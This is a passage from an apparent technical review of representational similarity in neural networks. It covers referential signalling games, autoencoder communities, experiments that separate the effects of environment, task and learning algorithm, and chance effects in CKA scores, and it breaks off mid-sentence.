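The explorer and the chaser affected each other only through their movements. If agents can also send signals, their rewards depend on whether one can use what the other sends, which gives them a stronger incentive to develop similar representations. In experiments, their representations often do become similar, and sometimes match almost perfectly. But the shared representation may lose much of its resemblance to the things the agents communicate about.

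### The referential game

Most of this work uses the referential game, a modern version of a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One round has four steps:

1. The speaker sees a target, such as a photograph of a fridge. In some versions it also sees the other items in the round.
2. It sends a signal, often a single symbol from a fixed vocabulary.
3. The listener sees the signal and a set of items in random order, such as the fridge and a sofa, and picks one.
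4. If the listener picks the target, both agents earn a reward.

The symbols have no meaning at first, so with two photographs to choose from, the listener guesses correctly half the time. Each success makes the speaker more likely to send the same symbol in a similar situation, and the listener more likely to respond to it in the same way. The reward doesn't require a symbol to correspond to a word such as "fridge", because any rule works if both agents follow it.

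### Agents that agree but drift from the images

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined the representations of agents that had learned this game. They used photographs of 463 kinds of object, and a pre-trained image classifier turned each photograph into 4,096 features. The speaker and the listener each learned their own representation of these features. In the same-image game, both agents saw the same two photographs, each of a different kind of object. In the different-image game, the listener saw other photographs of the same two kinds. For example, the speaker might see one beaver and the listener another. The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents on each game, using different random seeds.

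They then compared the speaker, the listener and the input features using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how similarly two systems arrange the same items. They expected all three to become alike. The input features already separated the kinds of object well, so the agents could have kept that arrangement.

| Game | Outcome | Pairs | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
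|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | Success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same images | Failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different images | Success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different images | Failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

In the same-image game, the two agents in each successful pair developed almost identical representations, which correlated only modestly with the input. In the four failed pairs, the agents' representations stayed closer to the input and were less similar to each other, which led Bouchacourt and Baroni to suggest that agents have to drift from the input to communicate. The different-image game gives this less support, because the representations of its failed pairs were no closer to the input than those of its successful pairs.

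Photographs of the same kind of object became less similar in the agents' representations. This counts against a harmless explanation of the drift, that the agents merged all dogs into one representation because they never had to tell one dog from another. On a standardised scale, the average similarity between photographs of the same kind of object was 1.94 in the input, 0.57 for speakers in the same-image game and 1.07 for speakers in the different-image game. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the speaker's representation. The similarity between photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

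The researchers also tested the agents on pairs of random noise vectors, where chance success was 50 per cent. Agents from the same-image game succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds with noise, but only 72 per cent when the listener saw different photographs of the same kinds of object. Agents from the different-image game succeeded in 87 per cent of rounds with noise and 83 per cent in their own game.

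### How two agents can agree and both miss the object

A simple rule could produce all these results. Suppose each round pairs a photograph of a fridge with one of a sofa, and the input features record the object (0 for a fridge, 3 for a sofa) and the brightness. Both agents represent only the brightness:

| Photograph | Input features | Both agents' representation |
|---|---|---|
| Dim fridge | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
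| Bright fridge | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Dim sofa | (3, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Bright sofa | (3, 0.9) | 0.9 |

The speaker sends one symbol if the target is the brighter photograph and another if it is the darker one. The agents win every round, because the two photographs always differ in brightness. Using Euclidean distances and ranks, the RSA score between the agents' representations is 1, but the score between either agent and the input is 0.09. In the agents' representations, the dim fridge is now closer to the dim sofa than to the bright fridge. The rule also works on noise, since one random image is nearly always brighter than another.

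These agents agree with each other, but neither could identify which photograph shows a fridge. A new listener that recognised fridges and ignored brightness could not use their signals. High similarity between partners' internal representations is therefore poor evidence that they share a representation of the world, unless each partner's representations also resemble the input.

Brightness is only an example, because Bouchacourt and Baroni could not identify the features their agents used. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that agents could compute something like a hash code, a short label derived from an image's low-level content. Such a code could work even when the listener must find the target among 128 images, where comparing two images is not enough.

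The noise test shows that the agents can communicate without recognising objects, but not that their representations have lost information about the objects, since two agents with exact copies of the input features could also agree on a rule for comparing noise. In another test, when the researchers swapped the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed in over 99 per cent of noise pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni take this as a sign that the agents compare the two inputs instead of naming each one. But a speaker that named each input would usually change its symbol too, so the drop in similarity between photographs of the same object is stronger evidence.

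### Better vision features do not stop the drift

The original experiment used an image classifier from 2015. Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, repeated the test with features from DINOv2, the network that learned from images without labels, as well as with CLIP and ResNet. The speaker could send messages of several symbols about photographs of everyday scenes. With all three kinds of features, the agents' representations became more like each other and less like the input. This drift was greatest with CLIP. With DINOv2, it occurred at all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length tested, though larger vocabularies reduced it.

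Many researchers hope that such games will produce compositional signals, in which each part has its own meaning. The usual measure is topographic similarity, the rank correlation between distances among the items and distances among their messages. For example, agents might name each room in a two-by-two grid with two symbols, the first for north or south and the second for east or west. The messages for neighbouring rooms then differ in one symbol and those for diagonally opposite rooms differ in two, so the score is 1. Swapping the messages for the northeast and southeast rooms lowers the score to −0.5, even though every room still has a unique message.

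Without any extra training pressure, topographic similarity correlated strongly with how alike the speaker's and listener's representations were (r = 0.84). Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose that the listener must work out the speaker's representation from its messages alone, which is easier if the messages are well structured. A rise in topographic similarity may therefore indicate that the agents have become more alike, rather than that their messages describe the images better.

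The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{align}} = (1-\rho_{SL}) + (1-\rho_{SI}) + (1-\rho_{LI})$$

where ρ is the RSA score and S, L and I are the speaker, listener and input. The first term alone would not prevent drift, since the brightness agents already satisfy it perfectly. With all three terms, both agents stayed close to the input without losing accuracy, and topographic similarity rose.

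The penalty did not improve the agents' performance on Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". Their training did not specifically require them to report which object had hit which. With the penalty, the agents also still communicated about noise better than chance. So keeping the input's geometry does not ensure that the messages use the relevant parts of it.

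All these agents used frozen features, as is usual in such studies. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that this work shows how signals relate to the input features, but not how communication changes the agents' vision.

### Communities that exchange partners

Communication can also improve representations. *Shaping representation through communication* (Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) starts from the autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short code and a decoder network reconstructs the image from it. An encoder with only one decoder can use any code that the decoder can learn to decode. Tieleman and colleagues instead trained a community of encoders and decoders with separate weights, pairing one of each at random at every step. The networks received no information about which partner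 they had. In effect, every encoder had to be compatible with every decoder, as in stitching without a joining layer.

They used communities with equal numbers of encoders and decoders, with 1 to 32 of each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1 to 8 of each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories). They then tested how well a linear probe could read the category from the codes. For 68 of the CIFAR-100 categories, they also compared the geometry of the codes with attributes people had listed for each concept, such as having whiskers.

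Larger communities reconstructed images less accurately, but probes classified the digits more accurately from their codes. On CIFAR-100, probe accuracy was higher for communities than for single autoencoders, but it stopped improving beyond two to four members. Similarity to the human attribute lists also rose with community size. These gains were small in absolute terms, but an ensemble of separately trained autoencoders did not match them, so they did not come simply from having more networks.

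Changing partners did not reliably produce a common code on its own. Encoders could still leave a "signature" in their codes, which allowed decoders to treat each encoder differently. A linear classifier tried to identify the encoder from the code:

| Community size | Chance | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
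| 16 | 0.063 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

Tieleman and colleagues therefore added a training term that penalised codes for revealing which encoder had produced them. This penalty cannot apply to a single autoencoder, which has only one encoder. Comparing a single autoencoder with the ensemble therefore cannot show whether a difference comes from the partners or from the penalty.

Later results on community size were mixed. According to the review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a larger-scale study in 2022 found no consistent advantage for bigger populations in generalisation or ease of learning. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) suggests that size had little effect because all the agents learned in the same way, and argues that populations need individual differences. The review also describes larger populations that did develop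 more compositional signals once agents alternated between speaking and listening. The number of partners therefore seems to matter less than how they differ and how they interact.

### Why a third agent can remove a misunderstanding

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) use a very small game to show the role of partners clearly. The speaker sees a red or green light, and the listener, in a separate room, opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right action. Both agents receive the same reward, but neither knows the rule behind it, and the speaker never sees what the listener did. The agents take turns in the two roles.

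Suppose opening is right for red and closing is right for green. Two agents, A and B, could settle on these uses of the signals x and y:

| Signal | A sends it for | B responds by | B sends it for | A responds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Red | Opening | Green | Closing |
| y | Green | Closing | Red | Opening |

Every round succeeds, but B opens the switch when A sends x, whereas A would close it if it received x. If a third agent, C, joins and sends x for red, only B responds correctly.

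Three agents that all communicate with one another from the start cannot succeed in this way. B and C must both respond correctly to A's signals, so they must respond to them alike. For the same reason, A and C must respond alike to B's signals. All three therefore interpret the signals in the same way, and they must also send them in the same way.

The simulations support this reasoning. Across 1,000 runs, pairs of agents earned the full reward, but the listener did what the speaker would have done in only 49 per cent of rounds. After a third agent joined, the group reached only 80 per cent of the maximum reward. When three agents had all communicated with one another from the start, the listener's response matched the speaker's in 98 per cent of rounds, and a fourth agent could join without lasting harm. If two of the three never communicated with each other, misunderstandings were as common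 as in pairs. Four agents did no better when they were split into two groups and each agent communicated only with the other group.

The pattern of contact therefore matters, not just the number of agents. Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, likewise found that well-connected populations converged on shared signals, while less connected ones formed local dialects. The agents in Kondylidis and colleagues' game had simple tables of signals instead of hidden layers, so that game's result concerns what signals mean to agents, not the geometry of their representations. Convergence on shared signals also doesn't prevent drift, because a whole community could agree on brightness.

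### Different views of the same thing

Showing agents views that differ in brightness can make them stop encoding it. Taylor, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022), in *Socially Supervised Representation Learning*, propose that agents who see the same thing from different positions can use each other's messages to learn what stays the same across views. They tested this with groups of three autoencoders. At each step, two of the three received different images from the same category, such as two handwritten sevens, as a stand-in for two views of one scene.

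Let $o_i$ be the image that agent i sees, $m_i$ its code with some noise added, and $d_i$ its decoder. Three of the losses they tried were

$$L_{\text{own}}=\lVert o_i-d_i(m_i)\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{match}}=\lVert m_i-m_j\rVert^2,\qquad L_{\text{cross}}=\lVert o_i-d_i(m_j)\rVert^2$$

The first is the ordinary autoencoder loss. The second makes the two agents' codes similar. The third, the cross loss, makes each agent reconstruct its own image from its partner's code. If one agent's seven leans left and its partner's leans right, the partner's code can convey that the digit is a seven but not how the agent's own seven leans. The cross loss therefore rewards codes for representing the digit but not for representing details of the particular drawing.

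| Training loss | Probe accuracy for MNIST digits |
|---|---|
| Cross only | 95.1% |
| Mostly own, some match | 92.3% |
| Own only | 87.3% |
| Match only | 11.4% |

Matching alone fails because the agents can satisfy it by giving every image the same code. That code carries no information about the image, so a probe does little better than guessing among the ten digits.

When both agents received the same image, the gain on MNIST was no longer significant. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, combining the own and match losses worked best and kept a significant advantage even with identical images. Taylor and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on one agent's codes on the codes of another. On MNIST, the classifier worked well for agents trained with the social losses but performed at chance for separate autoencoders. On CIFAR-10, only the combined loss produced clear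 agreement, and the agreement was much weaker than on MNIST.

With identical images and only the cross loss, this method is the same as Tieleman and colleagues' method, except for their penalty on identifiable codes. Taylor and colleagues found no benefit in that case, which they say seems to contradict the earlier result. The penalty, the datasets or the small size of the earlier gains might explain the difference.

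The improvement over ordinary autoencoders would also be harder for two robots in a flat to achieve. Pairing images by category gives the agents information about the categories the probe tests, which the researchers acknowledge is a weak form of supervision. Two robots looking at the same sofa would also share its colour and the lighting, so their codes might retain those as well as its category. Training also passed gradients from one agent's decoder into the other's encoder, which separate robots could not normally do.

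### Signals that reconstruct what the speaker sees

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, kept each agent's training fully separate. Each agent turns its observation into image features and then into a message of discrete symbols. It learns to reconstruct the features from the message, so the message has to carry information about what the agent sees. The other agents use reinforcement learning to learn how to act on the messages they receive.

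In one task, two agents each see a different CIFAR-10 photograph and must identify both. In another, they must open a red door and then a blue one, although each sees only a small area around itself. In the third, three agents look for a goal.

| Method | Photographs (average reward) | Doors (average reward) | Finding the goal (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
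| Messages learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| The same, with added incentives to signal and listen | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Messages learned by reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Reconstruction gave the best results in all three tasks. Training the speaker on reward as well made performance worse in the first two and no better in the third. Lin and colleagues think that rewards for communication add noise to the speaker's training because these rewards correlate too weakly with what the speaker sees.

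This is good evidence that tying signals to the input makes them easier to learn, but we can learn little from it about convergence. The researchers did not compare the agents' representations, and they note that agents need not use the same symbols for the same things. One robot's "7" could mean an open door and another's a closed one, as long as each had learned to read the other. The agents also had identical architectures and cooperative tasks. They broadcast whatever they saw, which might work less well when agents have to choose what to report.

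### Drawings that strangers can understand

In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) combines varied partners and differing views with drawn signals, which can resemble what they refer to. The speaker draws straight strokes instead of sending symbols. The listener sees the drawing and ten candidate images, including a different example of the target's category. Each agent can both draw and interpret drawings, and communicates with every other agent in its group.

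Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size, then tested speakers from one group with listeners from another. On MNIST, where chance is 10 per cent, these pairs succeeded in 22.9 per cent of rounds when each agent had practised only with itself, and in 89.8 per cent when the agents came from groups of 256. Agents achieved 95 per cent within their own groups. On CIFAR-10, success between groups rose from 15.7 per cent to 46.0 per cent with groups of 64, compared with 60 per cent within groups. Training stopped at the same within-group accuracy for every group size, so the improvement did not come simply from larger groups being better at the game. Making individual networks larger had no comparable effect.

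This goes further than the earlier community experiments because agents from different groups had never influenced one another, so they had to converge through something they had in common, such as the images, the drawing method or the network design. As groups grew, members of the same group became less alike in how they drew and interpreted drawings, while members of different groups became more alike. Success with strangers improved much more slowly when only one side varied, with many speakers sharing one listener or many listeners sharing one speaker.

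Kim also made reference drawings by optimising strokes only for visual resemblance to each image. Sketches from larger groups were closer to these references, and agents with closer sketches communicated better with strangers (correlations between distance from the references and success ranged from −0.50 to −0.74). Resemblance and success both increased with group size, so the correlations do not show that resemblance caused the success. It is still a plausible cause, because strangers can see the same shapes without knowing each other's conventions. Even in the largest groups, though, the sketches look highly abstract to people.

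## Environment, task or learner: experiments that vary one at a time

To find out whether the environment, the task or the learning method matters most, researchers have to change one and keep the other two fixed.

### The seed baseline

Suppose we train five robots to find the fridge and five to find the sofa, with the same network and algorithm. Because robots with the same target also differ from seed to seed, the effect of the task is only the extra distance:

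$$\Delta = D(A,B) - \frac{D(A)+D(B)}{2}$$

Here D(A, B) is the average distance over the 25 mixed pairs, and D(A) and D(B) are the averages over the 10 pairs within each group. If mixed pairs are 0.40 apart, fridge robots 0.30 and sofa robots 0.34, the effect of the task is 0.08. An effect of 0 would mean that changing the target makes no more difference than changing the seed. The robots could still differ a lot because of their seeds alone.

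The comparison must also use the same images for all ten robots, or a difference in habits could look like a difference in representation.

### Different targets in the same building

Wijmans and colleagues used this baseline with their navigation agents. They divided the objects in a scanned building in half and gave each of two groups of agents a different half as targets. Both groups had the same building, actions and form of reward. Each agent trained for about 61 million steps. The researchers then measured the PWCCA distance between agents at each visual layer and averaged the results over three random divisions of the objects.

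The representations of agents with different targets were no further apart than those of agents with the same targets. The result was similar in four more scenes and when a 35-layer version of ResNet replaced the compact visual network, SqueezeNet.

If the visual layers don't depend on the targets, agents should be able to reuse them. The researchers froze the visual layers of agents trained on one half of the objects and trained a new policy to find the other half. The agents with frozen layers needed fewer rounds of training to reach an average reward of 0.8 than agents that learned everything from scratch. Fine-tuning the old policy was faster still, so some general navigation skill also transferred. The frozen layers were also good enough for the full set of objects.

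Another experiment kept the task fixed and varied the environment, using six versions of one apartment with the same objects but very different layouts. The agents had to reach a point given by its coordinates, such as five metres forward and two to the left. Again, training on a different set of three layouts had no measurable effect on the visual layers. But these agents had a position sensor and a compass, so they may have needed the camera for little more than avoiding obstacles.

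The results are surprising, but they cover a narrow range of differences. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their two tasks are quite similar. Each group also had to find half the objects in the building, so both practised finding many targets in the same rooms. A robot that only looks for the fridge might develop more specialised vision.

The comparison also left out the recurrent layer, where the targets should matter most. The code for the current target enters the network after the visual layers, so those layers process the image without information about what the agent is looking for. The recurrent layer combines their output with the target code, and it could differ a great deal between the groups.

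PWCCA may also have missed differences in geometry, since it gave agents A and C a perfect similarity score in the four-room example despite the stretch in C's code. It could easily miss differences like those Park found with CKA between models trained on different tasks. The transfer test has the same limitation, because a new policy can learn to compensate for a stretch like C's. The navigation results are therefore good evidence that changing between similar targets leaves the *information* in the visual layers much the same, but weaker evidence about how that information is arranged.

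### Changing the scenery and the controls

In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on CarRacing, a game in which the agent sees a car from above and steers it round a track. They varied the game's appearance separately from the car's speed and controls. The grass could be green, red or blue, or the camera could be further away. The car could be slow, the actions could come in a scrambled order, or the agent could lose the option of doing nothing.

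The researchers cut each network after its convolutional layers and joined the front of one network directly to the back of another. Intact agents scored between 829 and 872 in the four visual versions of the game. A hybrid of two green-grass agents trained from different seeds scored only 175, and replacing the back half with one from a red-grass agent gave 167. Because changing the seed alone had already lowered the score so much, this test could not show whether colour mattered. Agents trained on several grass colours were no more interchangeable, and their hybrids scored between −67 and 13.

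This kind of failure is expected if the two networks' codes are similar but differ by a rotation. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) therefore added an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). They calculated it from pairs of images that showed the same position on the track in both versions of the game. They did not train either half any further.

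| Difference between the halves, besides the seed | Front half from | Score when joined directly | Score with an affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Green grass | 175 | 822 |
| Red grass | Green grass | 167 | 786 |
| Camera distance | Far camera | 152 | 714 |
| Slow car | Green grass | 148 | 764 |
| Scrambled actions | Green grass | 106 | 846 |
| No idle action | Green grass | 213 | 781 |

With the map, most of these changes lowered scores little more than a change of seed did. Moving the camera lowered them by about 100 points, perhaps because it changes how much of the track the agent can see. The result for the slow car is harder to interpret, because the hybrids' scores varied widely and intact agents scored 996 in that version.

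Ricciardi and colleagues count the last three rows as changes of task. But the car still has to get round the track in all of them, and scrambling or removing actions changes the controls rather than the goal. So these experiments mostly vary the environment, and we can learn little from them about what would happen if the agents had different goals.

The method worked much less well in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. For agents that differed only in their seeds, the map raised the hybrid's score from −413 to 19, while intact agents scored 221. When the back half came from an agent trained in weaker gravity, the map raised the score only from −276 to −242. This may mean that the rules of an environment affect representations more than its appearance does. But hybrids scored poorly even when only the seeds differed, and Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even slight mismatches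 make the spacecraft crash. After alignment, matched images had nearly identical codes in both games (average cosine similarities of at least 0.92), so cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a hybrid will work.

### A maze with an occasional shortcut

Environments can also differ in how often a useful option is available. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a simple maze with an invisible goal at the end of a corridor. A pink wall blocked a shortcut into the corridor in some episodes. The probability that the shortcut was open at the start of an episode ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 between groups of agents. The goal, the network and the algorithm (PPO) stayed the same.

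All the agents quickly learned the long way round. Those with p = 0.1 eventually took the shortcut about half the time when it was open, while those with p of at least 0.3 took it nearly every time. To see whether the agents represented the pink wall, Liu and Borisyuk mapped each unit's activity across the maze with the wall present and with it absent, and measured the difference between the two maps.

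Agents with a low p saw the wall more often, and early in training their units responded to it more strongly, but agents with a high p later overtook them. Among agents that had learned to use the shortcut consistently, sensitivity to the wall was high regardless of p. So seeing the wall more often gave an early advantage, but using it to choose a route mattered more in the end. Liu and Borisyuk think agents with a low p might catch up with enough training, in which case the environment would have changed how quickly the representation developed but not its final form.

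The agents also represented their intended route. Activity in the recurrent layer differed between agents heading for the shortcut and agents heading for the long path, even when they were in similar places. This difference was larger in agents that had encountered the open shortcut more often. But when the researchers made every agent follow the same recorded actions, and so receive the same views, the differences between the groups shrank or disappeared. This means that some of the apparent effect of the environment had come from differences in behaviour.

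Liu and Borisyuk measured what each agent represented, but not how similar two agents' representations were. Two agents can be equally sensitive to the pink wall and still have quite different representational geometry. A natural next step would be to run CKA on the recurrent layers under the same recorded actions, using the similarity between agents with the same value of p as the baseline.

### The same images with different labels

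Separating the task from the data is easier in supervised learning, because researchers can relabel the same images. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied how much of the data or the task the two networks in a pair shared. They trained ten pairs for each image dataset and six for text.

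The first experiment varied only the share of training examples that the two networks had in common. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, going from no shared images to complete overlap raised CKA from about 0.45 to 0.57. On TinyImageNet, another set of labelled photographs, it rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Small language models trained on Shakespeare went from 0.80 to 0.87. Autoencoders stayed near 0.99 throughout, which left little room for an effect. These figures come from straight lines fitted to the results. Most of the similarity was present even when the networks had no training examples in common. But the networks also shared a task and an architecture, so this result doesn't show that the environment behind the data caused the similarity.

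To vary only the task, the researchers made 800,000 images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. Both networks in a pair trained on all the same images, but with different labels:

| Labels for one network | Labels for the other | Approximate CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Digit | 0.01 |
| Two attributes | Two attributes, one of them shared | 0.33 |
| Shape, digit and colour | Shape, digit and colour | 0.65 |

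The last row is effectively a seed baseline, because both networks have the same images and the same task. Changing the labels reduces similarity from that baseline almost to zero. The first row resembles the earlier grid example of agents that report only a column or only a row.

One problem is that the tasks also became more detailed. The networks in the first row had to distinguish 8 shapes or 10 digits, and those in the last row 800 combinations. According to the contravariance principle, harder tasks should produce more similar networks anyway. Comparing two networks that both classified shapes would help separate the two effects. If they also scored about 0.65, the difference in task would explain the near-zero score. If they scored much lower, part of the rise would come from the number of distinctions.

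Li, Vu and colleagues also increased both kinds of overlap together, by giving the two networks more shared classes or text collections. CKA rose from about 0.58 to 1.00 for language models tested on text that neither had seen in training, but fell from 0.76 to 0.65 for CIFAR-100 classifiers tested on CIFAR-100 images. The researchers attribute the fall to a wider spread of features in the networks with more overlap, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CKA ignores uniform scaling.

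They conclude that data overlap and task overlap have the strongest effect together, because the mutual information between overlap and CKA was 0.360 for data alone, 0.566 for task alone and 0.747 for both. However, mutual information measures how well one quantity predicts another, not how much one changes the other. A small but reliable rise in CKA can score higher than a large but variable one, and a reliable fall counts as much as a reliable rise. The three figures also come from different mixtures of datasets and models. The individual CKA results are more informative, and they don't show that the combined effect is always largest.

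*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) gives more precise evidence that similarity depends on how tasks are related. Each of 48 models learned one of 16 mathematical properties of permutations, or orderings of a list, from one of three random seeds. Transforming the input makes some of these properties equivalent. For example, suppose one model counts how often a number is followed by a larger one, and another counts how often a number is followed by a smaller one. The first model's answer for 1, 3, 2, 4 is the same as the second's for the reversed list, 4, 2, 3, 1.

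For all eight such relations tested, CKA was higher when one model received the correctly transformed input than when both received the same input or one received a control transformation. The models had therefore learned related representations, and comparing them on the same input would understate their similarity. The same could happen with two robots in a symmetrical flat if one looked for a fridge at the east end and the other for a sofa at the west end.

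### Changing how the network learns

Two of the experiments described above changed the learner and kept the environment fixed. Halvagal and colleagues compared DQN with PPO, and Li, Ma and colleagues compared world models with different encoders. In both experiments, the change affected the representations.

Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether two vision models that are more alike than another two on one set of images are also more alike on other images. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 existing models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the pairs' scores on one dataset with their scores on another.

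Suppose the three pairs among three models score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for similarity on photographs of pets, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 on photographs of flowers. Every pair scores 0.1 lower on the flowers, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. The correlation therefore measures whether relative similarity carries over, not how similar the models are.

The correlation averaged 0.76 across all the models. It was highest for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest for comparisons between supervised classifiers and models trained on images with text. Architecture and model size made less difference. The image–text models were the most similar to one another, but their relative similarities carried over from one dataset to another less reliably than those of self-supervised models. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that models trained on labels or captions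 learn features for particular categories, and that these features suit other kinds of images less well.

They also tested whether models with similar accuracy have similar representations. This was largely true for datasets from a single domain, such as flowers. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity, which is some evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Perhaps varied scenes contain more clues, so networks can succeed by using different ones.

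These were existing models, so they differed in more than their learning objective. For example, only image–text models had trained on the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, was supervised. The researchers also took representations from different kinds of layer for different objectives. The objective and the task also changed together, because classifying images is a different task from matching two views of an image. Halvagal and colleagues' experiment is smaller, but it supports a causal conclusion better because the agents had the same maze and the same goal.

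### Comparing the causes

The three causes cannot be ranked by the size of their effects, because there is no common unit for a change from fridge to sofa, from green grass to red, or from PPO to DQN. Changing the task alone had no measurable effect in the navigation agents, but an effect spanning nearly the full range of CKA in the networks that classified shapes and digits. Both the measures and the tasks differed between these experiments. Agents that look for different objects still have to recognise the same walls and doorways, whereas a network can classify shapes perfectly without representing digits at all. The question of whether the task matters more than the environment is therefore too vague unless one specifies which distinctions the tasks require.

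A better test would vary all three causes in one experiment, but none of the experiments below does this. With two layouts, two targets, two algorithms and five seeds for each combination, it would need 40 robots. Researchers could then see whether, for example, changing the target matters more for robots trained with PPO than for those trained with DQN.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | What was compared | Result |
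|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijmans and colleagues, targets | Objects to find | Building, network, algorithm | Visual layers, by PWCCA | No measurable effect beyond the seed |
| Wijmans and colleagues, layouts | Arrangement of an apartment | Type of task, network, algorithm | Visual layers, by PWCCA | No measurable effect beyond the seed |
| Ricciardi and colleagues, CarRacing | Scenery, car speed or actions | Network, algorithm, goal of driving round the track | Scores of hybrids | An affine map restored most of the performance |
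| Ricciardi and colleagues, LunarLander | Background or gravity | Network, goal of landing | Scores of hybrids | The map helped much less, especially when gravity differed |
| Liu and Borisyuk | How often a shortcut was open | Goal, network, algorithm | Sensitivity to a landmark; encoding of routes | Early differences; similar landmark sensitivity in agents that mastered the shortcut |
| Li, Vu and colleagues, data | Share of training examples in common | Task, architecture | CKA | A modest rise in most cases |
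| Li, Vu and colleagues, labels | Attributes to classify | Images, architecture | CKA | A rise from about 0.01 to 0.65 |
| *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* | Mathematical property to learn | Set of test inputs | CKA, with and without transformed inputs | Higher when the transformation matched the relation between tasks |
| Park | Geometric tasks | Cities, architecture | CKA | Large differences between single tasks, smaller ones with two or more |
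| Ciernik and colleagues | Learning objective, along with other features of existing models | Images within each comparison | Whether relative CKA carried over between datasets | Most consistent for self-supervised models |
| Halvagal and colleagues | DQN or PPO | Maze, goal, body of the network | Which states had similar representations | DQN grouped symmetric states; PPO grouped states by best action |
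| Li, Ma and colleagues | Visual encoder | Environment, design of the predictor | Shared nearest neighbours; hybrids | Transformers more alike; ResNet remained apart |

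## Whether the measured similarity is real

Two networks can get a high similarity score without having learned anything in common. Some scores rise by chance when layers are wide or when many layers are searched for the best match. Networks of similar design may also represent the same inputs similarly before any training. These effects matter most for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so chance alone could make similarity seem to grow with capability.

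### How chance raises a score

In the four-room example, the codes of agents A and B differ only by a rotation and a doubling. Randomly shuffling B's four representations among the rooms preserves the shape of B's map but breaks its correspondence to the rooms. Linear CKA with A then takes one of six equally likely values: 1, 0.94, 0.47, 0.24, 0.24 or 0.06, with an average of 0.49. Shuffling the stretched agent C gives the same six values, so the 0.47 that A and C scored earlier is no better than chance. Even A and B's perfect score would occur in one shuffle out of six, so four rooms are too few to rule out chance.

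Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average of linear CKA over all shuffles of n inputs:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CKA}} = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)\,\mathrm{PR}(Y)}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here λᵢ is the variance along a representation's i-th principal direction. The participation ratio, PR, measures how many directions the representation effectively uses. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and d if it is spread evenly over d directions. The variances in A and B are in the ratio 1 to 4, so PR is 25/17, or 1.47, and dividing by 3 gives the 0.49 above.

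A wider layer can use more directions, so chance scores tend to rise with width. For two unrelated networks, each with d units that vary independently and equally, the average score over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 for 256 units, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096. The mutual nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level for k neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

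*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, describes how depth, as well as width, can affect similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so many, including Huh and colleagues, compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 2-layer networks have 4 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If chance scores varied independently around 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of 4 would average 0.23 and the highest of 1,024 would average 0.30. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the scores of deeper models.

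To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle in all its layers, and repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. After 200 or more shuffles, they set a threshold τ that at most 5 per cent of the scores exceed, counting the real score among them. The calibrated score is

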